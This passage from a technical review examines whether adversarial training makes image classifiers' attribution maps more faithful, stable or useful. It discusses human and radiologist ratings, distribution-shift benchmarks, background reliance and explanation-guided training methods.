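Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between the map for $x$ and the maps for images in $S$. To find the images in $S$, they train a small generative network for each test image, adding a loss term for the logit of the predicted class.

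They tested the new measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last among the attribution methods on the better network and fourth on the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both.

This makes the measure useful for comparing methods, but not yet for comparing vanilla and robust networks. Kiourti and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, and their measure uses the raw distance between maps. Halving every gradient halves that distance, so robust networks, which have smaller gradients, would score better even if their maps changed just as much in relative terms. The similarity condition was also loose in their illustrations, where $\delta$ was 5, because a logit change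 of that size can multiply the odds of a class by almost 150.

### Stable maps without adversarial training

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) normalise each map to length 1 so that scale doesn't affect the comparison. They search for the small perturbation that turns the map furthest from its original direction, with a penalty for changing the output. On ImageNette, the average sensitivity of a ResNet-50's gradient was 0.61 with ordinary training and 0.21 with adversarial training. Ignoring the penalty, these values correspond to turning the map by about 35° and 12°.

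Training on clean images with a large learning rate lowered the sensitivity to 0.10. Accuracy was 83%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network and 78% for the adversarially trained one. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the lower sensitivity by noting that large learning rates tend to lead training towards solutions where the loss changes gently as the weights change. They show that, under certain assumptions, the loss at these solutions also curves less as the image changes. Stable gradients therefore don't require training on attacked images, at least on this small dataset.

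Attribution maps can also be stable without being useful. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function, its sensitivity fell to 0.00, the best value in their comparison, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Similarly, when Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by how well the attributions of sets of pixels predicted the effect of removing those pixels.

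### Faithfulness measured by ROAD

ROAD is the only one of Bhusal and colleagues' measures that was designed to test faithfulness. Like Deletion, it removes the highest-ranked pixels first, but it fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the neighbouring pixels. Unlike ROAR, it does not retrain the network. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the $k$-th removal and $f$ is the network's output, the score is the average drop:

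$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

A higher score is better. The cells below list the three networks in the same order as before.

| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training changed the score for Gradient by no more than 0.03 on any dataset. It improved the score for Integrated Gradients by 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

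Changing the attribution method affected the ROAD score more than changing the training did. On the vanilla CIFAR-10 network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 and Gradient scored 0.20. Integrated Gradients also beat Gradient by at least 0.10 on the other two datasets. Someone who wants a higher ROAD score can therefore switch attribution methods and keep the vanilla network, which is ten points more accurate.

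The differences between networks are also hard to interpret. A network that fails more easily when pixels are replaced will show a larger drop for almost any map, and the published scores include no random ranking to correct for this. Smoothing raised Gradient's score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, but Song and colleagues found that blurring a map nearly always improves its ROAD score, so the maps may be smoother without being more faithful.

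### Ratings by 65 students

Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students saw Gradient maps for ten images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, with one map per image from each of the three networks. The 60 maps appeared in random order, and the students did not know which network had produced each one. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification.

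| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| With smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about one point, from disagreement to roughly neutral. Smoothing made the maps seem more informative but hardly affected trust. In the side-by-side comparison, students complained that the vanilla maps were noisy and that the maps from the adversarially trained networks left out parts of the object.

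The preference for less noisy maps is plausible, but the published significance tests are unreliable. The reported test statistics and p-values are consistent with an analysis of 280 ratings per network, whereas 65 people rating 20 images would give 1,300. Ratings by the same person are also not independent.

These ratings don't show whether the maps are faithful. The students couldn't tell which pixels the network had used, so they could only judge whether a map marked what they expected. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias: when a map highlights the object, people conclude that the network uses the object and that the map is correct, although either conclusion may be false. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility.

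On both datasets, the adversarially trained network made about twice as many mistakes on clean images as the vanilla network, yet students trusted its classifications more. A clearer map could therefore lead people to rely more on the less accurate classifier.

### Radiologists' ratings of medical maps

Experts who know where a disease is visible can judge more precisely whether a map marks it. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps from ResNet-50s trained on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of lung tumours. The researchers compared standard networks with two adversarially trained versions, one with a single set of batch-normalisation layers and one with separate sets for clean and attacked images, as in AdvProp.

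The radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each type. On their scale, 0 meant the map had no relation to the disease, 2 a doubtful moderate relation, 3 a definite partial relation and 5 a clear and unambiguous one. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Images | Vanilla | Adversarial, single normalisation | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
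| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The 2020 preprint of the study gives each radiologist's ratings separately. All six rated the dual-normalisation network highest on average for each of the three types of image, so the result doesn't depend on a single rater. But even this network's averages stayed below 3, the lowest rating that indicates a definite relation.

Blinding is a larger concern. According to the preprint, all six readers were co-authors, and one had helped to devise the study. The vanilla maps looked almost like noise, so the readers could probably have recognised them even without labels. The difference between vanilla and adversarially trained networks is probably too large for bias to explain all of it, but bias could more easily explain the smaller difference between single and dual normalisation on CT images.

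To test whether any kind of altered training image would have the same effect, one radiologist rated X-ray maps from networks trained with weak random noise, strong random noise or adversarial perturbations. Maps from the adversarially trained network received the highest average rating, 2.14, compared with 1.35 for strong noise and 1.14 for weak noise. Srinivas and colleagues had obtained clear gradients by training with random noise on ordinary photographs, so the type of image or the amount of noise may matter.

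The scale measures how well the map agrees with the visible disease. The preprint mentions networks that detect serious illness partly from a hospital department's tag on the X-ray, because patients from intensive care are more often ill. A faithful map for such a network would highlight the tag and get the lowest rating.

### Diagnostic accuracy with dual normalisation

Han and colleagues measured diagnostic performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On CT images, the AUC was 0.955 for the dual-normalisation network and 0.952 for the vanilla network. On the MRI scans, the two networks' AUCs differed by at most 0.003. Adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers reduced the AUC on both of these smaller datasets.

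For chest X-rays, the average AUC over seven findings was 0.864 with dual normalisation and 0.871 with vanilla training. Some individual findings differed much more. With dual normalisation, the AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart, but fell from 0.865 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung and from 0.857 to 0.794 for pneumonia. None of these differences was significant, but Han and colleagues tested only 202 X-rays and required a p-value below 0.001. The networks may be equally accurate overall, but this test could not rule out a meaningful loss for some diseases. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the dual-normalisation network did slightly worse than the vanilla one on three findings.

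A later medical study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, found no advantage for dual normalisation. For classifying renal cell carcinoma, the AUC was 0.960 with vanilla training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with dual normalisation. Dual normalisation also protected against attacks no better than ordinary adversarial training. The AUC differences are small, but they give no reason to expect dual normalisation to preserve accuracy better in every medical task.

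The ranking of the maps also differs from the ImageNet results, where the AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 localised objects less well than the robust version. A shortage of training data might explain part of this difference, since the advantage of dual normalisation was largest on the MRI dataset, which has only 917 scans. But the advantage was slight on the CT dataset, which has a similar number of scans.

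Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the maps make diagnoses more accurate. Such a test would require radiologists to diagnose patients with and without the maps.

### Do maps help people judge a classifier's answers?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran a test of this kind with photographs. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether a vanilla ResNet-34 had labelled each image correctly. Everyone saw the image, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one of four aids:

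- a GradCAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar according to the network's last convolutional layer

Each person was assigned one condition and answered 30 scored questions. The images came from ImageNet or Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds that most people find hard to tell apart. They included correctly labelled photographs, mislabelled ones and adversarial images. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

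| Aid | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people who saw GradCAM maps did almost exactly as well as those who saw only the confidence. With about 30 people per condition, this difference is uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way, so the maps could have helped or hurt slightly. On the dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence.

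Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Automatically accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold was then 80.8% accurate. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But the heatmap made without using the classifier also helped, so at least part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from showing how the network made its decision.

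Nguyen and colleagues also found that people's accuracy correlated poorly with the Pointing Game, weakly supervised localisation and IoU scores of the maps they were shown. The localisation gains of robust networks are therefore weak evidence that their maps would help people spot a wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues piloted Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose maps improve most with robust training, but dropped all three because the maps from their vanilla network were too noisy to be useful. Maps from a robust network might be clear enough to use. Measuring their benefit would require a control group that judges the same robust network's labels from its confidence alone, because a vanilla network makes different mistakes, some of which may be easier to spot.

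## Natural distribution shift and reliance on backgrounds

A new camera or location can change an object's surroundings without changing the object. A network that copes well with such changes probably relies mostly on the object, so we might expect its attribution maps to highlight the object too. Adversarial training could then improve explanations indirectly, but only if it improves accuracy under these changes and does so by making networks rely more on the object.

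### Comparing networks at equal clean accuracy

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on changed data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separated robustness from accuracy in a study of 204 ImageNet networks. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to the standard networks, which predicts accuracy on a changed test set from clean accuracy. If a network $f$ has clean accuracy $a_f$ and accuracy $s_f$ on the changed set, its effective robustness is

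$$\rho(f)=s_f-\beta(a_f)$$

Its relative robustness $\tau(f)$ is $s_f$ minus the accuracy of the same network without the special training, $f_0$. If $f_0$ lies on the curve, the two are related by

$$\tau(f)=\rho(f)-\big[\beta(a_{f_0})-\beta(a_f)\big]$$

Robust networks lose clean accuracy, so a robust network can do better under natural distribution shift than its clean accuracy predicts and still do worse than the vanilla network it would replace.

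Taori and colleagues found this for video. They scored each network on the frame it handled worst among frames that look nearly the same to a person. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for adversarially trained networks. The last row is for a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

| Test | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, average | +6.7 | −8.5 (ResNet-50s) |
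| YTBB-Robust, average | +4.9 | −0.7 (ResNet-50s) |
| ImageNet-R, best adversarially trained network | +22.7 | +5.7 |

If the two averages in the first row covered the same networks, the drop in clean accuracy would have caused a loss of about 15 points, more than twice the networks' gain.

Adversarial training did not help on new photographs of ordinary objects, even by the first measure. The tests included ImageNetV2, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Clean accuracy alone predicted the standard networks' results almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet). Among the other networks, effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A robust ResNet-50 that has lost 18 points of clean accuracy should therefore do worse on new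 photographs than a standard one.

The gain on ImageNet-R is the main exception. It is consistent with robust networks relying more on shape, since a drawing keeps an object's outline but not its texture. The network in the table also denoises its feature maps, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gain. An AdvProp network reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any network trained without extra data, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

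ImageNet-A can exaggerate differences of this kind. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, so less accurate networks score close to chance. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. AdvProp's small gain in clean accuracy could therefore lead to a large gain on ImageNet-A even if the network is no more robust than its accuracy predicts.

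### Noise, fog and new styles

A later benchmark, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested a much larger set of 706 robust networks on natural shifts and 15 kinds of corruption, with and without an attack. It included no normally trained networks for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training helps on changed data, but it can show whether more adversarial training helps.

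On CIFAR-10, adversarial robustness seems to do little to reduce the accuracy lost under natural distribution shift. The paper's main table lists 20 networks, with adversarial accuracies from 43.3% to 70.7%. On the changed data, the accuracy of the least robust network fell by 18.4 points (from 83.3% to 64.9%) and that of the most robust fell by 17.2 points (from 93.2% to 76.0%). All 20 lost between 16 and 19 points. The networks that did best on the changed images were mostly those that did best on the original ones, as with the standard networks in the 2020 study.

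These accuracies give equal weight to the corruptions as a group and the natural shifts as a group, which can hide large differences. Li, Wang and colleagues report some of these separately for adversarial accuracy:

| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Average loss of adversarial accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Shot noise | 8 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 |
| Impulse noise | 12 |
| Fog | 30 |
| Lower contrast | 32 |
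| Renditions such as drawings | 38 |

Robust networks thus kept most of their protection under pixel noise but lost much of it under fog or a new style. Pixel noise resembles the changes made to images in adversarial training, while fog and lower contrast alter the whole image in a coordinated way. There were exceptions to the average even for noise, and one training method lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise.

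The loss on renditions is compatible with the gain on ImageNet-R, because Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on drawings without an attack, whereas this benchmark attacks the drawings as well. The loss does mean that adversarial accuracy, which the twelve-network study used as its measure of out-of-distribution performance, can fall sharply when the images change.

### Noise on the object or on the background

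Accuracy on changed data doesn't show which parts of an image a network uses. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. People outlined the object in each photograph, along with attributes such as wheels, wings and floppy ears.

The test adds Gaussian noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar a$ their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

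$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean. For example, a network that is 60% accurate with noise on the object and 80% accurate with noise on the background has a mean of 70%. The largest possible gap is then 60 points (100% against 40%), so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A second network with accuracies of 65% and 75% has the same mean but an RFS of 0.17, so it depends relatively more on the background.

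Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new final layer for the ten classes. Every network was then at least 90% accurate on clean images, which avoids the large gap in clean accuracy that complicates most comparisons of vanilla and robust networks.

ResNets trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a significantly lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) than standard ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust ResNets make greater use of background information, though the networks as a whole were still more sensitive to the object than to the background. They got similar results when they gave the noise the same Euclidean length in both regions, which removes the advantage a larger region would otherwise have.

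Ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity in every network examined class by class, and noise on the background often degraded performance more than noise on the object. This is consistent with networks recognising ships partly by water and birds partly by sky or branches.

The result may also arise because noise destroys some kinds of evidence more than others. A network that recognises a ship by its outline may keep working when moderate noise covers the hull, while one that relies on the hull's texture fails. The first network would have the lower RFS even if both relied entirely on the ship. Since robust networks rely more on shape, this could account for part of the difference. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 210/255, which would obscure most outlines too, so comparing RFS at the strongest and weakest noise levels would help test this explanation. Replacing the background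 with one from another class would be a better test, because it changes the evidence without adding noise.

### How an attack budget can favour the background

A small example shows why adversarial training might increase reliance on the background. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and an image consists of two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The object's number is always 0.5 times the label. The background's number is 2 times the label in 95% of the training images and −2 times the label in the rest.

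Without an attack, a classifier that uses only the object is always right. But an attacker who can move the image by a Euclidean distance of 1 can change the object's value from 0.5 to −0.5, making this classifier always wrong. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because the attacker can only reduce the background's value from 2 to 1, which doesn't change its sign.

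No linear classifier does better than 95% under this attack, and every one that reaches 95% also mislabels all the unattacked images whose background disagrees with the label. To see this, let the weights $w_o$ and $w_b$ have a combined length of 1, and leave out any constant term. Surviving the attack when the background agrees requires

$$0.5\,w_o+2\,w_b>1$$

and labelling an unattacked image correctly when the background disagrees requires

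$$0.5\,w_o-2\,w_b>0$$

Adding the two gives $w_o>1$, which is impossible. Allowing a constant term leads to the same contradiction. If the background agrees with the label half the time in new data, the robust classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the classifier that uses the object stays at 100%.

In photographs, backgrounds are often large and object details small. Changing every colour value by 0.2 in a sky that covers half of a 224 × 224 image takes a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 55. Erasing a faint pattern in a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, with a typical contrast of 0.05, takes only 1.7. A network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 can therefore still rely on the sky but not on the pattern. An object's outline may also be too large to erase within the budget, so adversarial training could increase reliance on both shape and background.

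If the attacker in the example may alter only the background, the classifier that uses the object is always right, even under attack. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, train networks in much this way. They compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation, then set it to zero wherever a map marks the image as important. For bird photographs, that map can be an outline drawn by a person. It can also come from the gradient of a robust network, but if that gradient marks the background, the method will protect the background instead of the object.

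Redgrave and Czajka designed their method to preserve clean accuracy, and they report that it does so while keeping robustness high. The method might also make a network rely less on the background, which the RIVAL10 noise test could measure.

### What the maps should show

If robust networks rely more on the background, a faithful attribution method should mark the background more often for them, and their localisation scores should be lower. The twelve-network study instead found higher scores for robust networks with gradient-based methods, and no significant difference with the other methods.

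Both results can be right. A network could draw more of its evidence from the background and still get most of it from the object. If the object's share fell from 70% to 60%, the highest point of the map could stay where it was, leaving the Pointing Game score unchanged. A gradient also measures sensitivity to very small changes, while the noise in RIVAL10 is large. A robust network may respond little to small changes in the sky but strongly when heavy noise covers it. A gradient map would then leave out evidence that the network uses.

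The noise test is thus a further reason to think that the localisation scores rose because the gradients became easier to read.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared attribution maps with the outlined objects. Sorting photographs by how well the two matched helped them find background features that networks had learned to use. But saliency methods alone did not capture the trends in their noise test. Maps can therefore suggest which backgrounds to investigate in a single network, but comparing how much two networks depend on the background requires a test that changes the image.

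Running the noise test on the networks from the twelve-network study would show whether the robust networks with the largest gains in localisation also had the largest drops in RFS. If so, their maps would look better but describe their behaviour less accurately.

### Explanations that agree across locations

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, connected explanations and changed data in another way, by training for both. They used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from camera traps at four locations. They trained ResNet-50s on three locations and tested them on the fourth, so the test images showed the same kinds of animal against unfamiliar backgrounds.

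They first measured the quality of GradCAM maps with an Insertion score, rescaling each network's logit for the correct class to 1 so that the networks could be compared. With ordinary training, the average score was 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at new ones. Some maps marked tree branches even when the network had labelled the animal correctly.

Their training method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), needs no annotated maps. It takes two photographs $x$ and $x'$ of the same kind of animal from different locations and blends them in a random proportion $t$. With $g$ for the GradCAM map, the training loss penalises the difference between

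$$g\big(t\,x+(1-t)\,x'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad t\,g(x)+(1-t)\,g(x')$$

The map of the blended image should therefore match the blend of the two maps. A map that marks every pixel equally would trivially satisfy this, so the loss also penalises the total size of the maps.

DRE raised average accuracy across the four locations from 46.1% to 53.0% and the average Insertion score from 0.584 to 0.644. The accuracy gain ranged from 0.2 points at one location to 14.3 at another. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5% and the Insertion score from 0.819 to 0.840.

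The method works only to the extent that misleading backgrounds differ between the training locations, because the consistency penalty doesn't require the network to use the animal. If branches appear at all three locations and help to predict the label, a network can satisfy the penalty by marking them consistently.

Accuracy and map quality can also respond differently when parts of the method are removed. With one of the VLCS collections held out for testing, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 74.6% and an Insertion score of 0.758. Adding the consistency penalty alone raised accuracy to 78.1% but left the Insertion score about the same, at 0.756. Adding the size penalty alone lowered both, to 71.2% and 0.698. Only the full method improved both, to 80.2% and 0.772.

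### An explanation target in adversarial training

DRE uses no attacked images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add them, along with a target for what the map should look like. Their method, EGAT, has a loss with four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{egl}}+L_{\text{reg}}$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss on clean images.
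- $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences between a clean image and its PGD-perturbed copy, both in the predicted probabilities and in the GradCAM maps.
- $L_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the GradCAM map and a guide map.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ blends images of the same class, as DRE does, and asks for correct labels, consistent maps and small maps.

The guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so people don't have to outline the objects. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that it brings out object boundaries and often corresponds to meaningful content. But greyscale values measure brightness rather than importance, so for a black dog on snow, the guide would direct the network's attention to the snow.

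When networks were trained and tested on the same collection, their accuracy under attack rose substantially. On LabelMe, a VLCS collection, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.2% with ordinary training to 55.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.7%. Across the eight collections in VLCS and Terra Incognita, clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points.

The effect on explanations is less clear. Chen, Chen and colleagues use two scores that measure the drop in the probability of the correct class when part of the image is removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the region the map marks as most important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only that region, so lower is better. Compared with ordinary training, EGAT had better comprehensiveness on seven of the eight collections but worse sufficiency on seven of the eight.

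A network that loses confidence whenever part of an image is missing would produce this pattern, whatever its maps looked like. The two scores have much the same weakness as Deletion and Insertion when used to compare different networks.

The guide map itself did not reliably improve either score. Removing $L_{\text{egl}}$ made comprehensiveness worse on four collections and better on the other four, and it improved sufficiency on six. On LabelMe, for example, removing it improved comprehensiveness from 19.7 to 26.3 and sufficiency from 13.8 to 8.2.

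### EGAT on unfamiliar photographs

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested EGAT under distribution shift by training it on one VLCS collection at a time and measuring clean accuracy on each of the other three. EGAT beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 combinations and averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. They report no explanation scores for these tests, so the results don't show whether the attribution maps also improved on unfamiliar photographs.

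EGAT also had the best average rank of the six methods tested, but this ranking is doubtful because the table probably contains a copying error. For DRE and another method, SGDrop, three accuracies are identical when the training and test collections are swapped. DRE, for example, has 34.75% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and also the other way round. For the other four methods, swapping these two collections changes accuracy by 27 to 39 points. Such an error would not affect the comparison with ordinary training.

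A further experiment varied the quality of the guide map. The table gives accuracy on the three other collections for networks that appear to have been trained on Caltech101. (The caption names VOC2007 as the training set, but the values match the Caltech101 results elsewhere in the paper.)

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1% | 34.7% | 48.0% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
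| EGAT, greyscale guide with heavy noise | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| EGAT, guide from human annotations | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |

The last three rows differ only in the guide, so they are the best evidence here that directing a network towards the right region can improve accuracy on changed data. Guides based on human annotations raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points over greyscale ones, but they require the annotation work that the greyscale guide was meant to avoid.

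### Two goals in one loss

DRE improved both out-of-distribution accuracy and explanation scores, but its loss rewards consistent attribution maps as well as correct labels. EGAT's loss also combines several objectives. Success with such a loss shows that a network can have both properties, but it doesn't show that training for one will produce the other.

Li, Qiao and colleagues compared DRE with five other methods, which gives some idea of what happens without DRE. Four of the five had no explanation term in their loss. The fifth, CGC, has a term that encourages consistent maps when an image is transformed. The table shows results at new Terra Incognita locations.

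| Method | Accuracy | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 43.2% | 0.597 |
| Ordinary training | 46.1% | 0.584 |
| IRM | 47.6% | 0.520 |
| CGC | 47.8% | 0.298 |
| Mixup | 47.9% | 0.486 |
| DRE | 53.0% | 0.644 |

Without DRE, the rank correlation between accuracy and Insertion score is −0.9, so the methods that were more accurate at new locations generally had worse maps. On VLCS, the correlation for the same five methods is +0.5. Five methods are too few to establish either relationship, and most of the accuracies are close together. But the results do not support the idea that better accuracy on changed data comes with better maps.

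### Images from outside every class

Low confidence on images from outside every class is a separate goal from labelling a familiar object in a new setting. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained for this with a method called RATIO. It combines adversarial training on ordinary images with adversarial training on images from outside the classes:

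$$\min_f\;\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_i}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_o}L(x+\delta,\tfrac1K)\Big]$$

The second term trains the network to assign probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes, even after an attacker has tried to raise the network's confidence. A related method, ACET, combines this term with ordinary training on the labelled images.

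The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how often a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random outside image, first without an attack and then with an attack on the outside image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Detection | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
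| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

RATIO matched adversarial training's accuracy under attack, lost less accuracy on clean images, and was much better at detecting out-of-distribution images. The version in the table used a perturbation budget of 0.25 for in-distribution training images, half the adversarially trained network's budget.

Augustin and colleagues assessed explainability with counterfactual images instead of attribution maps. For a chosen class $k$, they searched for the small change that raises the network's confidence in that class the most:

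$$x^{(k)}=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon}p_k(z)$$

When a photograph is altered to raise an ordinary network's confidence in a chosen class, the result looks like the original with noise added. With a robust network, features of the chosen class appear, such as pointed ears for a cat or antlers for a deer. The alterations follow the gradient of the network's confidence, so these features probably have the same source as the clear gradients of robust networks.

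A counterfactual shows what would change the network's prediction, whereas an attribution map is meant to mark what supported it. Augustin and colleagues also judged the images by eye, without a score or ratings from other people, so their results can't be compared directly with localisation or Insertion scores.

Their results still give little reason to think that networks that are better at detecting out-of-distribution images also produce better counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and RATIO produced counterfactuals of similar quality, although RATIO was far better at detection. ACET was also better at detection than adversarial training, but its counterfactuals were worse. Without an attack, even the ordinary network was better at detection than the adversarially trained one, although its counterfactuals were only noise.

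RATIO's advantage was clearer when the search started from an out-of-distribution image. The adversarially trained network became highly confident before strong class features appeared, while RATIO's confidence generally rose only once they were visible.

Counterfactuals could also test for reliance on the background. If changing an image to raise a robust network's confidence in "ship" adds water around the object instead of turning the object into a ship, the network has learned to use water as evidence of a ship. Researchers could repeat this on RIVAL10, where the object's outline is known, to measure how much of the change falls on the background and compare the result with the noise test.

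## Accuracy and agreement with human attention across many networks

Twelve networks were too few to show whether more accurate networks have better or worse attribution maps. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the gradient maps of 84 networks with maps of what people consider important in the same ImageNet photographs. The networks include 50 CNNs trained only on ImageNet, ten vision transformers and 13 networks trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. (The categories in the paper add up to 85, the number that Fel and colleagues give on the project's web page.)

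Localisation scores and agreement with human attention maps both measure plausibility. Agreement with human maps is more detailed than a box-based score, because people also indicate which parts of the object matter most.

### Human maps from two games

The human maps come from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, one player marks the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to identify the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player marks it. Players mostly marked parts of animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

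The partner in Clicktionary is another person, while in ClickMe it is the CNN VGG-16. Using a network made it possible to collect maps for 196,499 images, compared with 200 for Clicktionary. However, players who want a quick answer have a reason to mark whatever VGG-16 recognises, so the ClickMe maps may favour networks that resemble it. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable, and they found a similar trend with both sets.

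### What 38% agreement means

Fel and colleagues used the plain Gradient method for every network, because it has no settings to tune. For each image, they computed the Spearman correlation between the network's map and the human one, then averaged over images. They divided this average by the agreement among people, which was 0.66. To measure that agreement, they randomly split the players into two halves 1,000 times and averaged the correlations between the halves' maps.

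DenseNet-121 had the highest alignment of any network with ordinary or robust training, at 38%, which corresponds to an average correlation with the human maps of only about 0.25.

A score of 100% is not the maximum. The map from all players is less noisy than a map from half of them, and the networks' maps are compared with the full one. The standard formula for combining two halves of a test puts the reliability of the full map at about

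$$\frac{2\times0.66}{1+0.66}\approx0.80$$

A perfect, noise-free map would correlate with it at about $\sqrt{0.80}\approx0.89$, or 135% on this scale. All the scores have the same divisor, so the ranking of networks doesn't change, but the percentages overstate how well the networks agree with people.

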